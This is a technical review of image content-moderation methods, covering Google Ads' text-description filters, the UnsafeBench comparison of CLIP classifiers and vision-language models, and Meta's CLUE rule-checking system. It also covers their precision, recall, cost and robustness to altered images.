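The idea of writing both kinds of description comes from an earlier Google project. In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), volunteers built classifiers for concepts such as "gourmet tuna". A volunteer wrote positive phrases ("seared tuna") and negative ones ("canned tuna"), and the system retrieved the images closest to each phrase for the volunteer to label. The system used the phrases only to find these images. It then used the labels to train a small classifier on embeddings from CLIP or from ALIGN, Google's own contrastive model. With 100 labelled images, this classifier did about as well as a single description. With 600, which took about 24 minutes, it did 16%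 better.

Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024) tested single descriptions on the same 14 concepts in *Modeling Collaborator*. Given only the concept's name, CLIP had an average recall of 94% and a precision of 47%. A fuller description from a language model raised recall to 96% but did not change precision. About half of the test images were positive, so a filter that flagged everything would have had roughly the same precision. The low precision is partly due to the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise F1.

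Enming Luo worked on both projects. The advertising system uses the phrases to decide whether an image is prohibited, while the earlier project used them only to find images for someone to label.

### Writing the descriptions and checking them against images

An expert starts from the policy text. Google's *Dangerous products or services* policy bans ads for tobacco, components of tobacco products, products that simulate smoking, and anything that directly facilitates or promotes tobacco use. A longer version from Google includes a non-exhaustive list of examples, such as cigars, snus and rolling tobacco.

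A language model then suggests cases the expert has overlooked and breaks a complicated rule into separate signals. The expert can also give it images that reviewers have already judged to be violations, and the model captions whatever stands out in them. For tobacco, this might produce "a pack of cigarettes", "an open tin of snus" and "rolling papers on a table".

Next, the system retrieves images that closely match each description. The expert looks at them and marks the description "in-scope" if it fits the policy or "out-of-scope" if it doesn't. The images can reveal problems that the expert might miss by rereading the description. For example, "Rolling papers on a table" might retrieve notepads. One volunteer in the study by Stretcu and colleagues wanted only real stop signs, and Toubal and colleagues later found that CLIP's embeddings couldn't easily separate real stop signs from drawings.

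A second check uses ads already judged permitted or violating. The system removes in-scope descriptions that often match permitted ads and out-of-scope descriptions that often match violating ones. The paper doesn't give the threshold for removal.

So the method still needs labelled images, though far fewer than it takes to train a classifier. Google calls it zero-shot, which is true of the encoder but not of the whole system, because the labels help decide which descriptions are kept. The labels also limit which faulty descriptions the check can find. For example, if someone has marked "a small round tin" as out-of-scope and the labelled violations include no snus, the description will pass and then count in favour of snus ads. The second check also only deletes descriptions, so it can't identify missing ones.

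### Counting the matches

When a new ad arrives, the system embeds its image and searches for the descriptions closest to it. Let $a$ be the number of in-scope matches, $b$ the number of out-of-scope matches and $m$ a margin chosen in advance. The rule is then roughly

$$a-b\ge m:\ \text{violation}\qquad b-a\ge m:\ \text{permitted}\qquad \text{otherwise}:\ \text{further review}$$

A fine-tuned language model that takes images as input does the further review and passes a case to a person if its confidence is low. The system also copies each violation verdict to very similar images.

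Here is how four made-up ads would fare with a margin of 3.

| Image in the ad | In-scope matches | Out-of-scope matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs on a shop counter | 6 | 1 | Violation |
| A broken cigarette, for a course on quitting | 1 | 5 | Permitted |
| Cigarette packs with large health warnings | 5 | 4 | Further review |
| A vape that looks like a highlighter pen | 0 | 0 | Not stated |

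Luo and colleagues send an image to the language model if it matches some descriptions without a clear majority, but they don't say what happens to an image that matches none, which is the case in the last row. Presumably it passes unless another filter catches it. Stable Diffusion's checker missed gore because gore matched none of its descriptions. Having a language model look for missing descriptions should make such failures rarer.

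Counting matches also gives near-synonyms extra weight. "A pack of cigarettes", "a box of cigarettes" and "cigarettes in a packet" would probably all match the same picture, so the same evidence would be counted three times. An expert who describes violations more thoroughly than exceptions would bias the count towards blocking, and the paper describes no correction for this.

It is also unclear how often the count is final. The paper describes automatic decisions, but it adds that Google uses the method to select candidates for the language model. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) show why this selection is needed in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. They started with 400 million ad images from 30 days, but the language model could review only about 400,000. They looked for images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a record of violations, or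 received high scores from older models. They then removed duplicates and sampled from the rest. The language model answered a question such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?"

All three of those signals depend on what Google has caught or trained for before. A description can find an ad unlike any in the records, if someone thought to describe its content. A false alarm also does much less harm at this stage, because it leads to one more call to the language model rather than blocking an ad.

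### Out-of-scope descriptions as exceptions

A single description such as "smoking, unless educational" would work badly because contrastive models largely ignore words like "unless". An out-of-scope description avoids this problem by stating what a permitted picture looks like. Google's *Tobacco* rule for websites that carry its ads distinguishes pages selling tobacco from educational material about it. An expert could express that distinction without negation by writing "cigarettes for sale in an online shop" (in-scope) and "a health leaflet about smoking" (out-of-scope).

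The count also handles conflicts better than the subtraction in CLIPGlasses, which would lower the score of a cigarette ad that shows a health warning on the pack. Under Google's rule, such an ad matches both kinds of description and goes to the language model.

But a description can capture an exception only if it is visible in the image, and much of Google's tobacco rule depends on what an ad sells. A film poster that shows an actor smoking isn't a tobacco ad, while a photograph of a plain wooden box might be advertising cigars. Adding more descriptions won't help with either case. The language model might not help much with the box, at least as Qiao and colleagues set it up, because they gave it only the image and a prompt.

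### The tobacco test

Luo and colleagues compared their method with an existing classifier on tobacco images, using human reviews as the standard.

| | Precision | Relative recall | Incremental coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 90.8% | 63.4% | 107.3% |
| Existing classifier | 89.1% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Relative recall is a method's share of all the violations that any of the compared methods found. Incremental coverage is the number of violations that one method found and the other missed, as a percentage of the number the other found.

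The paper doesn't report the overlap between the two methods, but it follows from these figures. Of every 100 violations that at least one method found, the descriptions found 63.4 and the classifier found 48.2. These add up to 111.6, so both methods must have found the same 11.6 violations.

| Found by | Share of all violations found |
|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 63.4 − 11.6 = 51.8% |
| Both | 11.6% |
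| Existing classifier only | 48.2 − 11.6 = 36.6% |

As a check, the incremental coverage should be $51.8/48.2=107.5\%$ for the descriptions and $36.6/63.4=57.7\%$ for the classifier. The reported figures are 107.3% and 57.3%. Rounding explains the first difference but not quite the second, which would need a relative recall of about 63.6%. The overlap is about 12% either way. The close agreement also rules out a third method that found many violations the other two missed, since that would have made both reported figures clearly lower.

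The two methods therefore mostly caught different ads. The descriptions found only 24% of what the classifier found ($11.6/48.2$), so replacing the classifier with them would have lost the other 76%. At the reported precision, the descriptions raise about 6.4 false alarms while finding 63.4 violations, and the classifier raises about 5.9 while finding 48.2. Using both looks much better, since together they would find all 100 violations with at most 12.3 false alarms, a precision of at least 89%.

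The 1.7-point difference in precision is weak evidence on its own. It would be statistically significant only with about 2,400 or more reviewed ads per method, and the paper doesn't give its sample size.

The paper also does not describe the existing classifier beyond calling it a binary classification model. If the classifier's training data were old or had few pictures of vapes and snus, retraining it might have closed much of the gap in recall. It is unclear whether the test included the fine-tuned language model. If it did, some of the 90.8% precision is due to that model rather than the descriptions.

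Tobacco is also a favourable subject because most tobacco products have a recognisable shape and a common name, and contrastive models handle such objects best. The category that includes tobacco, "Dangerous Products or Services", accounted for 13.1 million of the ads that Google blocked or removed in 2025, or about 0.2%. Misrepresentation accounted for 421.5 million, and it is often impossible to tell from an ad's picture whether the ad misleads people.

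### Violations that neither method found

Relative recall leaves out every violation that both methods missed, so neither 63.4% nor 48.2% is a true recall. A method from ecology gives a rough idea of how many there might be. Biologists mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of the next catch has marks. If the two methods here caught violations independently, the descriptions' 24% share of the classifier's violations would also be their share of all violations. The total would then be

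$$\frac{63.4\times 48.2}{11.6}\approx 263$$

for every 100 found, with 163 missed by both.

That estimate could be far off in either direction. If some violations are easy for any method to catch, such as a clear photograph of a cigarette pack, the real number missed is higher. If the experts wrote descriptions specifically to fill the classifier's gaps, it is lower. Still, the small overlap is a warning that many violations can be missed even when both methods have good precision.

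Google's public statistics have a similar problem. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* puts the share of violating ads caught before they ran at over 99%. The safety report defines this figure more exactly as a share of the ads that Google blocked or removed, so it excludes violating ads that nobody caught.

Measuring the misses requires checking content that no filter selected. Pinterest does this daily, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It draws a random sample of the content people viewed, and a language model labels each item under a written policy. Violations are rare, so the sampling favours items with high risk scores, and the calculation then corrects for this. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample gets a tenth of the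 weight. Items with low risk scores still have some chance of selection, so violations that every filter missed can show up. The same procedure on ads that Google let through would have given the tobacco test a real recall figure. (Pinterest keeps its own absolute rates confidential.)

### Later systems at Google and other companies

Google's more recent accounts emphasize language models. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), a team that again includes Luo, retrieve relevant examples for each ad and give them to a language model, which classifies the ad. They report that Google can enforce a new violation pattern within days. Google's safety report for 2025 credits tools based on Gemini, its family of language models, and doesn't mention descriptions or embeddings. Google may still use the descriptions to choose candidates, but nothing it has published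 since confirms this.

TikTok defines prohibited content with example videos rather than text descriptions like Google's. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which moderators or an algorithm pick a few videos from a new harmful trend, and the system acts on new videos whose embeddings are close enough to one of them. On three trends with 486 videos in total, it found 478 and the existing classifier found 7. The classifier had never seen these trends, so the comparison mainly shows how slowly a trained classifier adapts. TikTok needs about five days to update a classifier but can respond with examples within a day. TikTok kept the classifier, as Google did, and adding the new method raised the total number of moderation actions by 10.3%.

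A moderator who uses examples doesn't have to describe a trend in words, which is useful when it has no name yet. But someone has to find the first videos of the trend, whereas an expert can describe a violation before anyone has posted it.

Other companies instead generate a text for each item. Snap (2025) has a model write a structured description of every ad, partly for moderation, to complement embeddings that people can't read. *UNIVID* (2026) presents a video moderation system that first screens videos with embeddings, then uses two fine-tuned vision-language models to support the decision. The system also stores captions of the videos and searches them for new risks.

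Contrastive scores play an even smaller part in *CompAgent*, by Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services, which checks images for advertising and media companies. A language model reads the written policy and chooses among tools such as face detection, text recognition and a zero-shot detector based on CLIP. A second model then compares the results with the policy. On one test, the whole system had an F1 of 0.93, while the CLIP detector alone had 0.36. Most of the system's performance probably comes from another tool, LlavaGuard, a model that also reads the policy. It scored 0.91 alone on this test, which LlavaGuard's developers created.

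## UnsafeBench: descriptions, trained classifiers and policy-reading models on the same images

Google compared its descriptions with one other classifier, and only on tobacco. *UnsafeBench* compares eight filters on the same 10,146 images. Five are conventional classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which uses text descriptions, and Q16, which uses two learned vectors. The other three are general vision-language models that receive each image with a written instruction.

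### How the researchers chose and labelled the images

The benchmark's 11 categories come from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, as it stood in 2022. They are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, health and spam. Some of these rules make sense for an image generator but not for most other services, such as those under which a picture of a ballot box or a vaccination can count as unsafe. The last four categories contain 1,363 of the 4,048 unsafe images, about a third.

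To find images, the researchers turned the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model add ten examples per category, which gave 158 terms. They searched LAION-5B for real-world images and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers judged each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. They set aside 2,786 images as unidentifiable and labelled 6,098 of the rest safe.

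The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each annotator used the labels about as often as they appear in the final data, two annotators gave the same label to roughly two thirds of the images. A gap of a few points between two filters could therefore reflect whose judgement prevailed in the close cases.

The benchmark also can't contain a harm that none of the 158 search keywords retrieved, so it doesn't test whether a filter catches content that nobody thought to name. Search tools for such collections usually compare CLIP embeddings. If the tools used here did, the benchmark also lacks images that CLIP matches poorly with their keyword, which would favour filters built on CLIP. The safe images are still useful test cases because they resemble prohibited ones closely enough for a keyword search to find them.

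### Sexual content

UnsafeBench tests plain text descriptions only on sexual content, because it scores each conventional classifier only on the categories that classifier was meant to cover. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images.

| Filter | How its developers specified prohibited content | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Written definition | 0.847 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Text descriptions and thresholds | 0.785 |
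| LLaVA | Written definition | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | Written definition | 0.777 |
| MultiHeaded | Trained layers on CLIP, 800 AI-generated images | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | Trained layers on CLIP, web images | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | Network trained from scratch, about 160,000 images | 0.624 |
| Flagging everything | None | 0.786 |

The handwritten descriptions did slightly better than the classifiers that needed labelled examples. But 683 of the 1,054 images in this category are unsafe, so a filter that flagged all of them would also have an F1 of 0.786. A filter with 95% precision and 67% recall would have the same F1 and be much more practical. The paper doesn't give precision and recall for this category, so readers can't tell which kind of filter the checker is.

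The table isn't a clean test of the three ways to specify content either, because the filters differ in other respects. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, so its low score may be due to a weaker image encoder rather than to learning from examples. MultiHeaded and LAION's detector both use CLIP but were trained on very different images. The definition also covers sexual services and anything meant to arouse, while NudeNet was built to find nudity. NudeNet can therefore be marked wrong for not flagging a clothed person in a suggestive pose, even when it works as intended.

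The score of 0.785 also does not measure how well the checker detects violence, which its list omits. Sexual images make up 17% of the benchmark's unsafe images, so even a perfect filter for sexual content would miss the other 83%.

### Hateful images

The order of the older and newer methods was reversed on hate, where Q16 had an F1 of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423. The difference comes from their error rates. The precision figures below follow from those rates and the number of images.

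| | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful images missed | 30.6% | 14.4% |
| Safe images wrongly flagged | 16.6% | 42.5% |
| Precision | 45% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.533 | 0.423 |

GPT-4V found more of the hateful images than Q16 but raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. These lowered its F1 sharply because only 160 of the 990 images in this category are hateful. If the share were 65%, as it is for sexual content, the same error rates would give GPT-4V an F1 of 0.82 and Q16 0.78. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the filters. The mix also affects how F1 scores compare across categories, since flagging every image would score 0.278 on hate and 0.786 on sexual content.

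Some of GPT-4V's false alarms may come from the scoring. When a vision-language model refused to answer, the researchers counted the refusal as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's safeguards.

Both filters missed some neo-Nazi and anti-Semitic symbols, including a tattooed swastika. (The paper counts 58 hateful images that both missed, which can't be right for this category, because GPT-4V's error rate implies only 23 misses.)

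### A trained layer and a learned prompt on the same encoder

In a fairer comparison, UnsafeBench trained two kinds of filter on 80% of its images, both built on the same version of CLIP. One uses a small neural network on top of CLIP's image embeddings for each category. The other learns prompts, starting from sentences such as "This image is about something safe". The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA on the same images, and tested everything on the remaining 20% and on five outside collections.

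| Test images | Trained layers on CLIP | Learned prompts on CLIP | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID, rated for morality | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| AI-generated | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| Pornographic | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
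| Average of the five outside collections | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

(The averages here are recalculated from the rows above them. The paper prints higher ones for every method except learned prompts.)

The trained layers scored 17 points higher than the learned prompts on images collected in the same way as their training data, and 10 points lower on other images. They have many more parameters than the learned prompts, so they can more closely fit the peculiarities of one collection, including the habits of its three annotators.

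However, the pornography, self-harm and violence collections appear to contain only unsafe images, so the learned prompts may have done well on them just by flagging more images. Each method did better on one of the two other collections.

The comparison also lacks the original sentences without any training. Including them would have shown how much the labelled images add to a description.

### How much the written definitions helped GPT-4V

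UnsafeBench tested GPT-4V with three prompts. The first only asked the model to classify the image as "safe" or "unsafe", and the overall F1 was 0.61. The second added the definition of the category, which raised the score to 0.68. The third also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images, which raised the score to 0.71.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the definitions. But the last 3 points came from a sentence that didn't change the rule, so a written policy, like CLIP's descriptions, is sensitive to phrasing. The scores in the tables on sexual content and hate come from a majority vote over the three prompts. The vote had an overall F1 of 0.709, no better than the third prompt alone, and took three times as many queries as a single prompt.

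Each definition is a single sentence with no exceptions, which is much simpler than a real content policy. GPT-4V also received the definition for the category the image belonged to. In the hate category, the prompt described hateful symbols and negative stereotypes. A platform doesn't know which of its rules a new image might break, so it would have to supply all of them at once or query the model several times.

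### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer models don't always score higher on this benchmark. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested general models and guard models trained to judge content against a policy. Song and colleagues tested some of the same guard models a month later.

| Model | F1 in Bai and colleagues | F1 in Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.389 |
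| SingGuard-4B | 0.800 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.721 | Not tested |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Not tested | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | Not tested |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.071 |

Flagging every image in the benchmark would give an F1 of about 0.57, higher than GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro scored. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to understand images less well than GPT-4V, and it scored 0.863 on a pornography test in the same study. Different instructions are a more likely reason for its low score. Bai and colleagues' printed default policy has no category for health or spam, so a model that followed it perfectly would let those images through. That alone would lower the F1 only to about 0.92. Bai and colleagues also counted any answer without a clear verdict as wrong, while the original researchers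 counted refusals as "unsafe".

GuardReasoner-VL's two scores are even harder to reconcile. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists UnsafeBench among its sources of training images, so the model's high score isn't a zero-shot result. Yet it scored less than half that in the later study. Different prompts could explain the gap. If so, the model learned to classify these images well only when the prompt has a familiar form.

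In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave their models OpenAI's content policy. Their best model, SafeGuard-VL, scored 0.890 on sexual content, 0.506 on hate and 0.722 overall. The general model they started from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had scored 0.355, 0.245 and 0.417. Hate remained difficult even for a model trained for this purpose. SafeGuard-VL beat GPT-4V on both sexual content and hate but scored slightly below Q16 on hate, although the studies may not have used exactly the same images.

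Training a policy-reading model can also make it stop following the written policy and behave much like an ordinary classifier with fixed rules. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the most permissive policy. It scored perfectly on that policy and zero on the other four, because it called every image safe. Reinforcement learning on the same policy did much less damage. QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard model, scored 0.846 on its developers' own benchmark but 0.328 across the five policies.

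### Cost and speed

Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, so the researchers considered it impractical for large collections. At that price, classifying the 400 million ad images Google started from in its 30-day sample would have cost $8 million.

Small policy-reading models have since become much faster. The times below are seconds per image.

| Filter | *SafeVision* (2025) | Song and colleagues |
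|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.034 | |
| SafeVision-8B, verdict only | 0.065 | |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.096 | |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | | 0.164 |
| SafeVision-8B, with explanation | 0.313 | |
| Q16 | 0.562 | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 5.01 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | | 5.96 |

These times depend heavily on software and hardware. Q16 took almost six times as long as LAION's detector, although both run a CLIP image encoder followed by a very small calculation. SafeVision's developers also worked hard on speed, for example by making each category name a single token. Still, a small policy-reading model can now be at least as fast as a CLIP filter.

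Long reasoning is slow and doesn't reliably help. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B took 0.09 seconds to answer directly and 20 seconds when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 62.8% but lowered its F1 from 47.4 to 31.6.

If a platform stores its images' embeddings, a contrastive filter can compare old images with a new description without processing them again. A policy-reading model has to process every old image again when the rules change, and the times above don't include that extra work.

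### AI-generated images

A filter often does worse on images unlike those its developers used, a problem known as distribution shift. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker had an F1 of 0.833 on real-world images but 0.727 on AI-generated ones. LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and GPT-4V from 0.866 to 0.827. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-generated images, improved from 0.692 to 0.815.

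The generated images were noisier and more complex on average, and many showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, which classifiers trained on photographs often missed. Stable Diffusion's checker also did worse on generated images, even though it was built to screen them. This may be partly because people made some of the Lexica pictures with the checker switched on, so the gallery would include the pictures it missed but not the ones it blocked.

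But some of the differences arise because the two sets contain different shares of unsafe images. In the hate category, 22% of the real-world images are unsafe, compared with 10% of the generated ones. Q16's F1 on hate fell from 0.641 to 0.336. Even if its error rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful images would have lowered its F1 from about 0.60 to 0.43, which is more than half of the reported drop. For the checker on sexual content, the same effect explains at most about 0.06 of the 0.106 drop, so at least part of that drop comes from worse classification.

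As a remedy, the researchers recommend including AI-generated images in the training data. A filter made only of descriptions has no training data of its own, so its operator would have to change the thresholds, rewrite the descriptions or choose an encoder trained on such images.

### Deliberate evasion

People may alter prohibited images to get them past a filter. To measure how well each filter withstands this, UnsafeBench took images that the filter had classified correctly and made changes too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of these altered images that the filter still classified correctly.

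| Filter | Type | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Network trained from scratch | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Descriptions on CLIP | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| Q16 | Learned prompt on CLIP | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| MultiHeaded | Trained layers on CLIP | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | Trained layers on CLIP | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Vision-language model | 56.3% | 63.4% |
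| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 72.5% | 66.6% |

These averages overstate the filters' robustness because one of the four tests used random noise, which hardly affected any filter. On the three tests with changes designed to cause errors, robust accuracy on real-world images was 7% for NudeNet, 22% for Stable Diffusion's checker, 34% for LAION's detector and 65% for LLaVA.

UnsafeBench concludes that filters built on large pretrained models are harder to fool with altered images than a small network trained from scratch. The results fit that conclusion, but NudeNet is the only small network of this kind in the test. The vision-language models' advantage is also uncertain. LLaVA uses CLIP as its image encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain its lead over the CLIP filters. The researchers had to design the alterations differently for models that answer in words, which may have made those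 models harder to fool within the same limits. They couldn't test GPT-4V this way because the method requires access to a model's internal calculations.

A filter with a public encoder and fixed descriptions is an especially stable target. Anyone can run an exact copy as often as they like without the operator noticing. Whatever gets past the copy will also get past the original until the operator changes the filter, which can take years. Q16 dates from 2022, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* still uses it in 2026. Trained classifiers and policy-reading models are just as exposed once their developers publish them.

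Fine-tuning a vision-language model on the moderation task is the only defence with a measured benefit in UnsafeBench. After LLaVA was fine-tuned on the benchmark's images, its robust accuracy was 95.2% on the test images and 91.2% on AI-generated images from another collection. The researchers used the same kinds and strength of image changes as before, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who had studied the fine-tuned version.

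Replacing the encoder from time to time would also make the target less stable, though UnsafeBench didn't test this. The change should be easy for a filter made of text descriptions, whose operator would only have to encode the same phrases again and set new thresholds, while a trained classifier would need retraining on the new embeddings.

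## Meta's CLUE: written rules, with CLIP only choosing which to check

UnsafeBench gave each vision-language model the right category in advance, which a platform can't do. But CLIP can narrow down which rules might apply to an image with little compute, even if it is bad at determining whether the image breaks them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a system mainly from Meta in which CLIP picks the relevant rules and a vision-language model checks whether the image violates them. CLUE doesn't require anyone to label images for training.

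The researchers tested CLUE with 14 one-sentence rules, nine about nudity and sexual poses and five about injury and death. These are much simpler than a platform's full policy, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests at several levels of detail. For example, CLUE's list bans any picture of visible internal organs, while Facebook allows still images of them behind a warning screen. The rule on injuries that indicate imminent death shows how the system works.

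### Rewriting the rule

In CLUE, a language model scores every rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity and revises any that score below 9. The original rule, which bans bloody injuries that "appear shocking and seem likely to cause their imminent death", scored 7. The revised rule, which bans injuries that "indicate imminent death based on the severity of the injury", scored 9.

The revision removes "shocking", which depends on the viewer. But applying the rule still requires a medical prognosis from a picture, so a 9 seems too high. The scores are also noisy. The rule against showing someone in a shower or bath got a 10 in the original list and a 9 in the revised one, though its wording was the same. One point can decide whether CLUE rewrites a rule, as with the rule on deaths from guns, explosions and stab wounds, which started at 8.

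### Choosing rules with CLIP

CLIP then compares the image with the text of each rule, and CLUE keeps the rules whose cosine similarity with the image is above 0.22. The words "should not" in a rule have little effect on CLIP's score, so a bloody picture still scores high against a rule that forbids bloody pictures, as it must for CLUE to select that rule.

On the test images, this step discarded 67% of the rules, leaving between four and five of the 14 per image, and kept 96.6% of those that an image truly violated. Most of the rules CLIP keeps at this threshold don't apply, so using it alone to detect violations would be very inaccurate. Because CLIP only selects which rules to check, its false alarms only add some processing time for the vision-language model. Google's ad review also uses descriptions partly to select candidates for a language model.

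At 25 words, the injury rule is longer than the texts CLIP handles well. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) reports in its supplement that LongCLIP, which accepts longer texts, discarded 73.7% of the rules and reduced recall by only 1.7%.

### Splitting the rule into conditions

A language model splits each rule into simpler conditions. For the injury rule, they are:

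1. People are visible *or* animals are visible, *and*
2. the body has visible, bloody injuries, *and*
3. the injuries seem to cause imminent death.

An image violates the rule only if it meets all three. The language model does this once per rule, and CLUE reuses the result for every image.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o ten times on one difficult picture. It was wrong every time about the full rule but answered correctly when they asked about a single condition. On the whole test, splitting the rules into single conditions raised accuracy from 82.7% to 87.4% with the small model InternVL2-8B, and from 82.2% to 86.2% with LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

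Each condition joined by "and" also adds a chance to miss a violation. If the model detects each of the three conditions 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it detects all three only $0.97^3\approx 91\%$ of the time.

### Correcting the bias towards "yes" or "no"

For each condition, CLUE asks the vision-language model a yes-or-no question and reads off the probabilities of the two answers. The score is

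$$m=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

A cutoff of 0.5 works badly because models tend to give the same answer to some questions whatever the picture shows. InternVL2-76B scored many images of fatal injuries below 0.5 on the third condition. On other questions, models tend to say "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half of the correct answers were "yes". Newer work, such as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), still finds that models rely more on language than on the image. For example, a model can call bananas yellow when the picture shows bananas of another colour.

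CLUE therefore asks the same question without the image. Call that score $m_0$. With the published settings, CLUE decides that

$$m<0.7\,m_0:\ \text{condition not met}\qquad m>0.8+0.2\,m_0:\ \text{condition met}$$

and anything in between needs a closer look. *BTS* (2026) also removes the image to estimate what a model would answer from language alone.

If $m_0$ is 0.20 for "the injuries seem to cause imminent death", the two limits are 0.14 and 0.84. The scores below are invented.

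| Picture | Score | Cutoff of 0.5 | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a scraped knee | 0.05 | Not met | Not met |
| A deer with a deep wound | 0.40 | Not met | Closer look |
| A soldier with a fatal wound | 0.90 | Met | Met |

The correction only stops CLUE from rejecting the deer picture too early. It never makes CLUE accept it outright, since that requires a score of at least 0.8.

The closer look begins with a second correction, for misleading backgrounds. In one example, a model wrongly classified an animal's throat as slit because there was blood on the ground around the animal. CLUE uses an object detector to find the relevant part of the picture, removes that part and scores the condition again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, CLUE treats the condition as met.

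In the published algorithm, however, this step can only accept conditions. If blood on the ground pushes the score to 0.95, the first test accepts the condition before the second one runs, so the algorithm doesn't prevent the error that motivated it. The step's measured benefit was also small, with recall rising from 90.5% to 91.2%.

If a condition is still undecided, the model reasons about it at length and then summarises its verdict. With InternVL2-8B, this raised precision from 76.2% to 84.9% and the average time per image from 16.7 to 22.2 seconds. According to the supplement, only 3.2% of conditions needed long reasoning. But the average image needed it 1.16 times, which implies about 36 conditions per image, roughly the number expected from all 14 rules. The 3.2% therefore seems to include conditions that CLIP had already ruled out. Among conditions that reached the vision-language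 model, the share was probably closer to 10%.

### Results on generated images

Wang and colleagues made about 1,400 test images with an image generator, half violating one of the rules and half borderline safe. They compared CLUE with two simpler methods that used prompts asking for a direct "yes" or "no". The first prompt asked whether the image was unfit for public viewing, without giving any rules, and the second included all 14 rules. The table gives F1 scores.

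| Vision-language model | No rules | All rules in one prompt | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.683 | 0.534 | 0.866 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.267 | 0.487 | 0.879 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.871 |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.691 | 0.846 | 0.949 |

Two of the models did worse with all the rules in the prompt than with none. An 8-billion-parameter model using CLUE did better than a 76-billion-parameter model given all the rules at once.

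The gains were largest on rules that few people would guess. The next table gives recall for InternVL2-76B.

| Rule | All rules in one prompt | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing with teeth exposed | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| Kneeling with an open mouth | 32.0% | 100% |
| Legs spread by more than 90 degrees | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| Injuries that indicate imminent death | 100% | 92.5% |
| Partially decayed bodies | 90.0% | 77.5% |

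On the injury rule, the simple prompt and the question without any rules made no errors, while CLUE missed three of the 40 violating images. CLUE had a harder task, because it had to name the right rule while the simpler methods only had to call the image unsafe. Still, its extra steps brought no benefit here. The safe images were easy to tell apart from the fatal injuries, since the prompts for the safe images described injuries such as a scraped knee or a bandaged arm. None of those prompts described a severe wound that the victim would survive, so the test can't show whether CLUE can judge when death is imminent.

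CLUE also handled changed rules without retraining. The researchers altered two rules, for example from lying on a bed to lying on grass, and added one about cannibalism. F1 with InternVL2-8B was 0.872, almost the same as before. But 12 of the 15 rules were unchanged, so performance could be moderately worse on the other three without changing the average much.

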